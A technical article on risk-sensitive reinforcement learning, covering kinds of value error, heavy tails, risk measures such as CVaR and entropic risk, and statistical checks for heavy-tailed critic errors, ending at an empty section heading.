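# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning when value errors have heavy tails

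## Returns, critics and three kinds of value error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Most methods look for the behaviour with the best average result. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning evaluates an action by the whole spread of its possible results, especially the worst ones. This matters most when bad results are rare but very large, as with a trading strategy that earns a little on most days and loses years of profit on one. Many methods assume that the errors around a predicted value follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), under which such extremes almost never happen. How much harm that assumption does depends on which errors are meant, and the literature uses "value error" for at least three different things.

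### The learning problem

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′, which may depend partly on chance. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which may also be random. Control engineers usually write the same problem with costs instead of rewards, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

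The return G is the sum of all the rewards that follow an action, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the same discount factor keeps the return between −100 and 100 however long the agent runs.

The return can be random because the world or the policy can be. The true action value, written Qπ(s, a), is the mean return for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A value function gives the mean return for every state, or for every state-action pair. The agent does not know the true action values, so it learns an approximation Q(s, a), called the critic. In a small problem, the critic can be a table with one entry per state-action pair; deep reinforcement learning uses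 a neural network. In actor-critic methods, the policy is a separate learned function, called the actor, which is trained using the critic's predictions.

Most critics learn by temporal-difference (TD) updates. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, explain the idea with a drive home in which the "reward" is the number of minutes each leg takes and γ is 1. On leaving the highway the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10. The TD error is the time spent plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction: 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes. With a step size of one half, the prediction for "leaving the highway" goes up by 2.5 minutes, to 17.5, and the driver can make that correction while he is still behind the truck. In general form:

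δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here α is the step size, a′ is the next action, and r + γQ(s′, a′) is the target. Using the critic's own prediction for the next state in the target is called bootstrapping.

The drive from the highway exit took 23 minutes, 8 more than the predicted 15. Those 8 minutes are the sum of the TD errors on the remaining legs, 5 + 3 + 0, so each TD error is the part of the total error that arose on one leg. Sutton and Barto prove that the total error is always such a sum, with later TD errors discounted, as long as the critic stays fixed during the episode.

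"TD error" usually means the target minus the prediction, and that is the meaning used below. It can also mean the amount by which a prediction changes in an update, divided by the step size. The two are equal when the critic is a table, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) shows that they differ once the critic generalises across states. In a linear critic that learns from one transition at a time, the change divided by the step size equals the target-minus-prediction error multiplied by the squared length of the state's feature vector. In the paper's tests on the Atari game Breakout, the discrepancy was larger for a network of 6.7 million parameters than for one of 0.4 million.

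### How the three errors come apart

Suppose a critic predicts Q(s, a) and the agent then collects the return G. The surprise splits exactly into two parts:

G − Q(s, a) = [G − Qπ(s, a)] + [Qπ(s, a) − Q(s, a)]

The return G differs from its true mean because of the outcome spread, the variation that remains even with a perfect critic. The difference between the true mean and the critic's prediction is the estimation error. A TD error compares the prediction with a one-step target partly computed from the same critic's output, so it is neither of these.

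Suppose a deterministic corridor has three states with rewards 0, 0 and 10, γ is 1, and the critic is a table that starts at zero and learns with a step size of one half. The TD errors are 0, 0 and 10 on the first walk, 0, 5 and 5 on the second, and 2.5, 5 and 2.5 on the third. Some of these errors are large relative to the total return, even though that return is always 10 and so carries no risk. A TD error can also be zero when the prediction is wrong, as it was for the first state on the first two walks, when the critic predicted 0 and the true value was 10.

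Suppose two actions each end the episode. The safe one always returns 5, while the risky one returns 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and −490 in the remaining case, a crash. Both have a mean of exactly 5, so an ordinary critic, which predicts only means, gives them the same score even when its estimation error is zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the possibility of equal means with different risk to explain why some critics learn the whole distribution of returns. A perfect critic may even give the riskier action a higher score. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid world with a path along a cliff edge, where wind knocks the agent off with a probability of 5%. The cliff path has an average return of 4.8 and the sheltered path always returns 4, so an agent that maximises the mean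 walks along the edge.

The risky action also keeps producing TD errors after learning has finished, +5 nearly every time and −495 at each crash. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a decomposition that covers both examples, in which the average squared TD error equals the variance of the target plus the squared gap between the target's mean and the prediction. In the corridor the variance is zero and the error comes entirely from the gap, whereas for the risky action under a perfect critic it comes entirely from the variance, which is 2,475. Prioritised replay, a common technique that retrains the critic most often on stored transitions with large TD errors, therefore keeps replaying noisy transitions from which the critic has nothing left to learn.

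A critic can match the target's mean and still be inaccurate, because the target includes the critic's errors about the next state. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows this for the Bellman error, which is the TD error averaged over possible next steps. (The paper defines both errors with the opposite sign, which does not affect their size.) If a critic is too high by 100 everywhere and γ is 0.99, the target is too high by 99, so the Bellman error is only 1. A critic whose predictions are off by 1 in random directions also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. On standard control benchmarks, Fujimoto and colleagues found that critics trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had a lower Bellman error but a higher estimation error than critics trained by an iterative method.

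The three quantities are separate, but they influence each other, and this matters most with rare events. An agent that tries the risky action 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the crash. In that case, a table critic trained on those tries predicts a return of 10, which is 5 too high, and its TD errors all go to zero. The wide outcome spread has then caused an estimation error that the TD errors don't show.

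### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from chance, and epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists random rewards, random transitions and randomness in the policy as the sources of aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning. Roughly, the spread of outcomes is aleatoric, estimation error is epistemic, and TD errors mix the two in proportions that change during training. This mapping is useful, but it fails in several cases.

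Epistemic uncertainty describes a state of belief, while estimation error is a critic's actual error. They need separate names because a critic can be confident and wrong, as the agent with 100 lucky tries shows. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) separates epistemic uncertainty from the scatter of returns by treating the workings of the environment as unknown. Each candidate environment has its own distribution of returns, and epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the mean returns across candidates. If the crash probability in the example might be either 0.5% or 1.5%, the mean return is either 7.5 or 2.5. More trials will gradually settle which, but the returns will stay just as scattered.

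The term "estimation error" concerns only the mean. Someone who does not know how often the crash happens is also uncertain about the tail, and for a risk-sensitive agent that uncertainty may matter more than uncertainty about the mean.

Published methods apply the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" directly to their networks' outputs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, treat the scale of the TD errors as aleatoric, but in the corridor example this is wrong while the critic is still learning. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues define the epistemic part as the distance between the prediction and the mean of the bootstrapped target. By Fujimoto's argument, that distance can be small while the estimation error is large. Clements and colleagues warn against estimating the spread of outcomes from a single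 learned return distribution, because far from the training data the network's errors change the spread of its output. They train two networks and count only the variation on which both agree as aleatoric. In the cliff world, agents with either measure of risk learned to take the sheltered path, but the agent with the naive measure took longer to find it and fell more often before it did.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers want to distinguish, and that the resulting overlap in meaning has led to methods with shaky foundations. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although the term is often defined that way. It constructs an uncertainty that involves no chance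 and that no amount of ordinary data reduces, but that a single observation of a different kind would remove. A similar problem is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent that never tries an action can collect data forever without learning what the action does.

### Tails, kurtosis and the tail index

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre, and distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different tails. The literature mostly discusses three shapes. The Gaussian tail falls roughly like exp(−x²/2), so each equal step outward reduces the probability by a larger factor than the step before. In the Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, each step reduces it by the same factor. The Student-t distribution resembles a bell curve near the centre, but far out its probability falls only as a power of the distance. The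 one-sided Pareto distribution has the same kind of tail. The table compares the probability of a value far above the mean when all the distributions have a variance of 1.

| Distance above the mean | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 740 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 140 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 620 |
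| 10 standard deviations | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 4,800 |

The Laplace and Student-t distributions have nearly the same tail probability at three standard deviations, but at ten their tail probabilities differ by a factor of almost 600. This makes it hard to choose between them using data that stop at three standard deviations.

A distribution is usually called heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than exponentially. The Student-t and Pareto distributions fit this definition, but the Laplace distribution is only heavier-tailed than a Gaussian. Researchers use the term in different ways. Kim and colleagues use it when excess kurtosis is positive, while Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use it for distributions whose higher moments are infinite.

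Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace. Kim and colleagues work with the generalised Gaussian family, whose density falls like exp(−|x|^β) and which contains both as special cases, β = 2 and β = 1. Its excess kurtosis is

Γ(5/β)Γ(1/β)/Γ(3/β)² − 3

where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers. Smaller β gives larger kurtosis. Kurtosis is a single average, however, and a high value need not mean a heavy tail. The risky action with its 1% crash has an excess kurtosis of about 95, and it has no tail at all beyond −490.

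For power-law tails the natural measure is the tail index, the number a in a tail probability that falls like x^(−a). Doubling the threshold divides the probability by 2^a, so a smaller index means a heavier tail. The index also decides which averages exist. For a positive quantity X, the mean of X^k equals the integral of k·x^(k−1)·P(X > x) over all positive x. With a power-law tail the integrand behaves like x^(k−1−a) far out, and the integral is finite only when k is less than a. Hence:

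- a at or below 1: the mean is infinite, and so is any average over the worst outcomes, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR);
- a above 1 and up to 2: the mean is finite and the variance infinite;
- a above 2 and up to 4: the variance is finite, but the fourth moment, and with it the kurtosis, is infinite;
- a above 4: mean, variance and kurtosis are all finite.

For a Student-t distribution, the tail index equals the degrees of freedom, so the Student-t in the table has finite variance and infinite kurtosis. Cayci and Eryilmaz test TD learning with Pareto noise of index 1.4, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. They cite the running times of logic-puzzle solvers and transmission times in wireless networks as real examples of this kind.

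Returns cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, because the return is then bounded and all its moments are finite. In such environments, a tail index can only describe how quickly probabilities fall over some range short of the bound, though that may still be the range that matters.

### What squared error assumes

Critics usually learn by minimising the squared TD error, and this is where the Gaussian assumption tends to enter. If a target y follows a bell curve with mean q and standard deviation σ, the negative logarithm of its probability density is

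(y − q)²/(2σ²) + log σ + constant

When σ is the same for every transition, only the squared difference depends on the prediction q. Minimising squared error then gives the same answer as maximum likelihood, which chooses the prediction that makes the observed data most probable. When σ varies from state to state, the formula divides each squared error by the variance for that transition, so noisy transitions count for less and minimising plain squared error no longer gives the maximum-likelihood answer.

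It is tempting to conclude that a critic trained on squared error relies on Gaussian errors and must go wrong without them. That does not follow. For any target with a finite variance,

E[(y − q)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − q)²

and since the variance does not depend on q, the best prediction is the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. Bickford Smith and colleagues derive the same result from the choice of loss alone. The risky action confirms it: the average squared error is 2,475 for a prediction of 5, the true mean, and 2,500 for a prediction of 10.

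A heavier-tailed likelihood is not automatically safer, either. Maximum likelihood under Laplace errors of constant scale minimises the absolute error, so the critic learns the median return. For the risky action, the median is 10. The critic's estimate would therefore not reflect the crash at all, and unlimited data would only make this more certain.

Heavy tails make the mean harder to learn from a limited sample. In the experiment with index 1.4, Cayci and Eryilmaz found that the error of ordinary TD learning did not die away and sometimes grew. The Gaussian assumption causes a different problem when someone uses a fitted mean and standard deviation to estimate the probability of a disaster. The risky action has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 50, so the crash is ten standard deviations below the mean. A Gaussian gives an event that far out a probability of about one in 10²³,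 but the actual probability is one in a hundred.

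## Choosing a risk measure and a tail level

An agent that should avoid rare disasters needs to minimise a risk measure instead of its average loss. Under a Gaussian model, the choice of measure would matter little, because the mean and standard deviation would determine all the usual measures. With heavier tails, two measures can rank the same pair of actions in opposite orders, and some measures are infinite.

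### Four measures on one pair of actions

Let X be the loss, meaning the return counted as a cost. (Many papers work with rewards and look at the lower tail, which only changes the signs.) The simplest approach adds a variance penalty to the mean:

E[X] + c·Var(X)

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that X exceeds with probability p. If the distribution has jumps and no loss fits exactly, VaR is the smallest loss that X exceeds with probability at most p. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction p of outcomes. It equals the mean at p = 100% and approaches the worst possible loss as p shrinks to zero, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, use an equivalent formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, which for losses reads:

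CVaR(X) = min over t of { t + E[max(X − t, 0)]/p }

The VaR is a value of t that attains the minimum. Entropic risk, the measure behind exponential utility, is

(1/b) log E[exp(bX)]

where a larger b > 0 means a stronger aversion to risk.

Suppose two actions, A and B, both lose 1.9 on average. A loses nothing in 90% of cases, 10 in 9% and 100 in 1%. B loses nothing in 90% of cases and 19 in the other 10%.

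| Measure | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 0.05 × variance | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| VaR, p = 5% | 10 | 19 |
| CVaR, p = 5% | 28 | 19 |
| Entropic risk, b = 0.01 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Entropic risk, b = 0.1 | 54 | 4.5 |

A's variance is 105.4, which gives 1.9 + 5.3 = 7.2. Its loss exceeds 0 in 10% of cases but exceeds 10 in only 1%, so its VaR at 5% is 10. The worst 5% of its outcomes are the 1% with a loss of 100 and 4% with a loss of 10, so their average loss is (1 + 0.4)/0.05 = 28. For the entropic risk at b = 0.1, the mean of exp(bX) is about 221, of which 220 comes from the 1% event. The logarithm of 221 is 5.4, and dividing by b gives 54.

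Only VaR ranks A as safer, because it does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. A's VaR would still be 10 if its rarest loss were a million. VaR can also penalise diversification. A loan that loses 100 with probability 4% has a 5% VaR of 0. Splitting the money equally between two independent loans of this kind raises the VaR to 50 but lowers the CVaR from 80 to 52. CVaR never penalises diversification, which is one of the properties that make it a "coherent" risk measure. *Burning RED* (2024) cites coherence as one reason for CVaR's popularity.

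Variance has a different defect: it counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk. If the score is the mean loss plus c times the variance, with c = 0.3, a certain loss of 10 scores 10. An even chance of losing 10 or nothing gets a worse score, 5 + 7.5 = 12.5, even though it never loses more than 10.

The variance penalty in the table is also what entropic risk at b = 0.1 becomes when its series expansion is cut off after the second term. For A, the cutoff keeps 7.2 out of 54. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Expectation* that mean-variance methods drop the higher moments, which is acceptable only when risk aversion is close to zero.

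The entropic risk parameter b has units of one over the loss, so switching from dollars to cents without changing b makes the agent far more cautious. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes this dependence on units by taking a tail mass p and minimising (1/b) log(E[exp(bX)]/p) over b. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) describes EVaR as coherent and as a close approximation to VaR and CVaR. The approximation to CVaR is poor for action A, where the EVaR at 5% is about 77 and the CVaR is 28.

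### Infinite risk, and what a bound on losses changes

Variance is finite only if the tail index a is above 2, and CVaR only if a is above 1, but VaR exists for any distribution. Entropic risk is infinite for every power-law tail, for any a and any b > 0, because exp(bx) eventually outgrows any power of x. EVaR is also infinite, because every choice of b gives an infinite value.

Exponential tails are the borderline case, where entropic risk is finite only for small b. Su and colleagues encounter this in problems without discounting, where entropic risk can be infinite even though the mean loss is finite. For example, if every step costs 1 and the process stops with probability 10% after each step, the mean loss is 10, but the entropic risk becomes infinite once b reaches about 0.105. EVaR is still finite for this loss.

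When rewards are bounded and discounted, all these measures are finite, but some can still depend almost entirely on the bound. The table shows a Pareto loss that exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5) for x above 1, with losses above a cap set equal to the cap.

| Measure | Cap at 100 | Cap at 10,000 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, p = 5% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| CVaR, p = 5% | 18.1 | 21.7 | 22.1 |
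| Variance | 29 | 388 | infinite |
| Entropic risk, b = 0.1 | 33 | 9,862 | infinite |

The loss reaches the cap of 10,000 one time in a million, and that event accounts for nearly all of the 9,862. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove more generally that, for bounded returns, entropic risk tends to the worst case as b grows. They also point out that an estimate from the logarithm of a sample average is biased towards optimism. Here, a sample of a thousand losses would almost certainly not include one at the cap. For tails like this, with an index between 1 and 2, CVaR is the only one of the four measures that reflects the size of extreme losses and barely changes with the cap.

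### Risk of the whole return or risk at every step

An agent acts many times, so a designer can apply the risk measure once to the total loss (static risk) or again at every step (nested risk, also called dynamic risk). To compute nested risk, the designer starts at the last step, replaces the uncertain future loss with its CVaR, treats that number as a known loss, and repeats the calculation one step earlier.

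Static and nested CVaR can differ greatly. If a loss of 1 occurs only when two independent 10% events both happen, the total loss is 1 with probability 1%, so its static CVaR at p = 10% is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. Nested CVaR is calculated one step at a time, starting from the end. Once the first event has happened, the remaining loss is 1 with probability 10%, so its CVaR is 1. One step earlier, the agent faces a 10% chance of that 1, so the CVaR is 1 again. Nested CVaR would still be 1 if the loss required ten such events in a row. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes this as compounding the risk of poor outcomes at every step.

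Nested CVaR can be more or less cautious than static CVaR, and Lim and Malik give small problems in which it errs in each direction. For example, suppose half of all episodes always lose 1, and the other half lose 10 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. At p = 10%, each half has a CVaR of 1, so the nested value is 1. The static value is 1.45, because the worst tenth of all episodes includes every loss of 10.

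The static and nested calculations always agree for the mean. They also agree for entropic risk without discounting, where both give (1/b) log(0.99 + 0.01e^b) in the example with two events. With discounting, they agree only if b is multiplied by γ at each step, which makes the agent less averse to later risks. Jonnalagadda and colleagues keep b fixed and therefore optimise the nested version. They prove that, for a fixed policy, the gap between the nested and static values shrinks in proportion to b as b goes to zero.

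### Why the lowest CVaR at each step can be the wrong choice

Static CVaR is usually closer to what people mean by the risk of a policy, but it is time-inconsistent, so the best plan at the start can look wrong halfway through. Consider an episode that ends without loss 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the agent reaches a state where it must either accept a certain loss of 99 or take a gamble that loses 100 with probability 20% and nothing otherwise. Let the tail level p be 10%.

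At the start, planning to gamble carries a 4% chance of losing 100, for a CVaR of 40. Planning to accept the certain loss carries a 20% chance of losing 99, for a CVaR of 99, so gambling is much the better plan. But once the agent reaches the state and recalculates CVaR, the gamble has a CVaR of 100 and the certain loss has a CVaR of 99, so the agent abandons its plan to gamble.

This causes problems for a popular way of using a critic that learns the whole distribution of returns, which is to compute each action's CVaR in the current state and choose the action with the lowest. In the example, this rule accepts the certain loss, so it fails to minimise static CVaR. It can also fail to minimise nested CVaR. Suppose an agent can choose either a certain loss of 99 or a chain of two independent 20% events that loses 100 only if both happen. The learned distribution for the chain has a CVaR of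 40, so the rule picks the chain. But the chain's nested CVaR is 100, so minimising nested CVaR would mean choosing the certain loss.

Both examples are numerical versions of counterexamples by Lim and Malik, who prove that the rule does not in general reach either optimum. The rule fails because it scores the whole remaining loss while assuming that later choices will follow a recalculated CVaR. Lack of memory is not the cause, since the best policy in each example depends only on the current state.

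### Adding a running budget to the state

The standard repair, which *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, uses the minimisation formula for CVaR. For a fixed t, the part that depends on the policy is E[max(X − t, 0)], the expected overspend beyond a budget of t. That is an ordinary mean, so ordinary methods can minimise it, provided that the agent knows how much budget remains. After a cost c the remaining budget becomes

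t′ = (t − c)/γ

where the division by γ allows for later costs counting less. The agent treats the pair of state and budget as its new state, and an outer search finds the best starting budget. In the gambling example the best starting budget is 0. On reaching the choice, the agent compares an expected overspend of 20 for the gamble with 99 for the certain loss, and it keeps to the plan.

The best action in a given state can depend on how much of the budget is left. Suppose the choice is between a certain loss of 30 and a gamble that loses 60 with probability 40% and nothing otherwise. With 40 left, the expected loss beyond the budget is 0 for the certain loss and 8 for the gamble. With nothing left, it is 30 for the certain loss and 24 for the gamble, so the gamble is better. Lim and Malik explain the dependence on history by saying that an agent that has already collected a large total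 reward can take riskier actions. An agent that has used up its budget may take them too, because every further unit of loss then counts the same and only the mean matters.

The agent does not need to track a budget if its only decision is when to stop and the reward at stopping depends only on the time and the current state, because there are no accumulated rewards to remember. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that a rule based on time and state alone is optimal for static CVaR in this case. However, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a popular alternative to tracking a budget, which splits static CVaR into a recursion over risk levels, can give suboptimal policies, despite published claims to the contrary. A similar decomposition is correct for VaR.

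The original budget method is hard to learn from, because the agent receives no signal about overspending until the end of the episode. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, also prove that its update rule has only one bounded solution, a value of zero everywhere, which contains no information about the task. Their version charges the agent at each step for the overspend that the step adds:

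max(c − t, 0) − max(−t, 0)

A cost of 5 with 3 left in the budget incurs a charge of 2, and once the budget is gone, every cost is charged in full. If the starting budget is not negative, the discounted charges add up to the same final overspend, so the objective has not changed. The new update is also a contraction. Each application multiplies the distance between any two bounded value functions by at most γ, so repeated updates converge from any bounded starting point. Because the next budget follows from the cost, one observed transition can update the values for every budget level at once.

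Muni and colleagues tested this on a small grid world with a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for each crater, where the robot sometimes slips. With 5,000 budget levels and p from 1% to 100%, their agents had better CVaR than a risk-neutral agent at small p and entered fewer craters as p fell. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. The error bound from rounding the budget is the spacing between budget levels times γ/((1 − γ)p). With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 0 and budgets from −100 to 100, 5,000 levels are 0.04 apart. At p = 1% the bound is 396, which is larger than the range of possible returns. In the experiments, though, the gap between the upper and lower estimates vanished as the budget levels became finer. All the tests stored values in tables, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

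### Long-run CVaR

For a system that runs indefinitely, such as an energy storage system or a factory machine, the cost of a typical period may matter more than a discounted total. Long-run CVaR is the CVaR of the cost in one period after the system reaches steady operation. It needs no budget, because *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a fixed, possibly randomized policy based only on the current state attains the optimum.

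However, long-run CVaR ignores the timing of costs. One bad day in every ten and ten bad days in a row out of every hundred have the same long-run CVaR, although only the second may exhaust a company's reserves. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* and recommend the measure for controlling how often costly periods occur and how severe they are. Their convergence proofs require costs with finite variance, so the proofs do not cover every case in which CVaR exists.

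In one example, the best policy repeatedly cycles an energy store through three levels. The CVaR of the pooled costs is 18.41 at p = 10%. Averaging the CVaRs calculated separately at each level gives only 13.66, because the worst tenth of all periods is not spread evenly across the levels. Reporting an "average CVaR" can therefore understate the risk considerably.

Wang and colleagues also compare their algorithm with the one from *Burning RED* on a machine-replacement problem. With Gaussian costs, their algorithm ended at the best policy in all 30 runs, and the *Burning RED* algorithm did so in 28. This is weak evidence of an advantage, since the initial settings already selected the best policy, and under other settings both algorithms succeeded in every run.

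### The case for exponential utility

Jonnalagadda and colleagues propose replacing CVaR with exponential utility. They argue that CVaR leads to time-inconsistent policies, is hard to optimise because the objective is not convex in the policy, and describes only one tail instead of using all the moments.

The first objection, time inconsistency, applies to static CVaR but not to nested CVaR. Since the paper's own algorithm optimises a nested criterion, the comparison is partly between nested and static risk. Static CVaR is hard to optimise, but the budget method reduces it to a family of ordinary problems with a larger state. Using all the moments is an advantage only when they exist and the agent has enough data to estimate them, and both conditions often fail when the tails are heavy.

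Their rule caps b at the absolute value of the mean return divided by the variance, both estimated from a risk-neutral policy. For action A the cap is 0.018, which gives an entropic risk of about 3.7. If the variance is infinite, the sample variance keeps growing with more data, which pushes b towards zero and makes the agent nearly risk-neutral where the tail is heaviest.

Their experiments do not clearly favour exponential utility either. In a cliff-walking task, their risk-averse agent kept farthest from the edge, while the CVaR agents kept no consistent margin. In a portfolio test on US shares, trained on 2013–2019 and evaluated on 2021–2023, the version selected on 2020 data gained 22%, with a largest fall of 23.1%. A CVaR method that learns the whole return distribution gained 47%, with a largest fall of 19.1%. The two methods also differ in their critics, so the result does not isolate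 the effect of the risk measure. Jonnalagadda and colleagues say they aimed for a simpler method with one adjustable parameter, not for the best score. But in the portfolio test, more cautious settings of that parameter did not steadily reduce the largest fall, which was 23.1% at the least cautious setting, 13.4% at the middle one and 24.9% at the most cautious.

### Setting the tail mass

The choice of p should start from the size and probability of the harm to be avoided. If an accident has cost H and probability q, where q is below p, and nothing worse can happen, it contributes qH/p to the CVaR. An accident with cost 10,000 that happens once in 100,000 episodes therefore adds only 2 at p = 5%, but 100 at p = 0.1%. A large p can also make the CVaR insensitive to the shape of the tail. Wang and colleagues ran the machine-replacement problem with Gaussian costs and again with Student-t costs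 of the same variance and 5 degrees of freedom. At p = 10%, the best achievable CVaR was 15.22 with Gaussian costs and 15.21 with Student-t costs.

The choice of p also depends on the period that X covers. If X is the loss on one trading day, the worst 1% of outcomes occur two or three times a year. An owner who could survive a severe loss only once in ten years should set p to about one day in 2,500, or 0.04%.

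The data may not support such a small tail level. A thousand independent returns contain about ten from the worst 1% and probably none from the worst 0.04%. For a Pareto loss with tail index 3, the standard error of a CVaR estimate is roughly 20% of its value with ten tail outcomes and about 7% with a hundred. With an index of 2.2, these figures are about 50% and 16%, and at 2 or below the standard error is infinite. A small tail level also magnifies errors in a learned critic. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) uses a formula for CVaR that divides the expected shortfall below the budget by p, so at p = 1% an error of 0.01 in that shortfall becomes an error of 1 in CVaR.

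When the harm requires a smaller p than the data can support, a designer can train at the smallest p that leaves perhaps a hundred tail outcomes and assess rarer losses separately, with a fitted tail model or simulated accidents. Comparing policies across neighbouring values of p also helps, and the method of Muni and colleagues covers them all in one training run. In their grid world, the robot changed from the short corridor to the longer, safer route at a p of about 50 to 60%. The exact value of p matters little if the policy stays the same over the whole plausible range. If the policy changes within that range, the designer has to decide which losses are worth avoiding.

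## Checking value errors for heavy tails

A designer can check for heavy tails by collecting a critic's errors and measuring how often extreme ones occur. The main difficulty is that errors pooled from many states can look heavy-tailed even when each state's errors are Gaussian. Most published measurements of TD errors pool errors this way.

### Collecting the errors

The designer first has to decide which error to study. To study the outcome spread, the designer collects complete returns from one state and action and subtracts their average. To study the estimation error, the designer compares that average with the critic's prediction, which can take a lot of data. Returns from the risky action with the 1% crash have a standard deviation of about 50, so even an average of 10,000 returns has a standard error of 0.5. TD errors are much easier to collect, because every step produces one.

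The designer should record each TD error separately. Rojas and Lee write the TD error of a deep network as an average over a batch of transitions. This is unsuitable for studying tails because averaging 256 independent errors, for example, divides their excess kurtosis by 256. The TD error can be defined as the target minus the prediction, or based on the change in the prediction. In Rojas and Lee's experiments, the gap between the two shrank as training converged, so the choice of definition matters most early in training.

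The errors should come from new episodes, with the critic and policy frozen. Stored transitions include actions from older policies, and the critic's errors on them may be unusually small because it has already trained on them. Errors from neighbouring steps are correlated, so a thousand errors from five episodes contain much less information than a thousand from separate episodes.

The last step is to group the errors by state and action. In a simulator, the designer can return to the same state many times and repeat the action. Otherwise, the usual approach is to group similar states, subtract each group's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This is misleading when groups are small. In a group of five, no value can lie more than 1.8 sample standard deviations from the group's mean, so the scaling removes the extremes that the check is meant to find. The groups need to be large, or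 the scale has to come from separate data.

### Four checks

The table shows the result of each check in a large sample. For the last two checks, the designer examines one tail at a time and reverses the sign of the errors to study results worse than predicted.

| Check | Gaussian | Laplace | Power law with index a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile-quantile plot | straight line | ends bend away from the line | ends bend away more sharply |
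| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 3 | infinite if a is 4 or less |
| Mean-excess plot | falls | flat | rises with slope 1/(a − 1), if a is above 1 |
| Hill estimate, using fewer and fewer extremes | keeps rising | keeps rising | settles near a |

A quantile-quantile plot shows the sorted errors against the values expected from a Gaussian sample of the same size. If one tail is longer than the other, both ends of the plot bend in the same direction. The end points are unreliable in small samples. The largest of 100 Gaussian values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but it varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.43. Plotting a few hundred simulated Gaussian samples alongside the data shows how much the ends can bend by chance alone.

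For Gaussian data, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about √(24/n), or 0.49 for 100 errors. With heavy tails, the estimate is usually too low because most samples miss the rarest extremes. Its maximum also depends only on the sample size, and for five numbers the uncorrected excess kurtosis can never exceed 0.25. Kim and colleagues compute excess kurtosis from five TD errors, one per critic. Their bias correction raises the maximum to 5, and they acknowledge that the estimate is noisy.

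The mean excess at a threshold u is the average amount by which errors above u exceed it. The mean excess plot shows how this average changes as u rises. The right-hand end depends on very few errors. Above the second-largest error only the largest remains, so the plot always slopes downward at the end, even when the errors follow a power law.

The Hill estimate uses the k largest errors, x₁ to x_k, and the next largest as the threshold:

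1/a ≈ (1/k) × [ln(x₁/x_{k+1}) + … + ln(x_k/x_{k+1})]

For a true power law, the standard error of the estimated exponent a is about a/√k, so using k = 25 extremes gives an uncertainty of 20%. The formula gives an exponent even for data with no power-law tail. In large Gaussian samples, it gives about 4.7 from the top 5% of values and 7.7 from the top 1%. A designer should therefore plot the estimate for many values of k and trust it only if it levels off.

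### How pooling produces heavy tails

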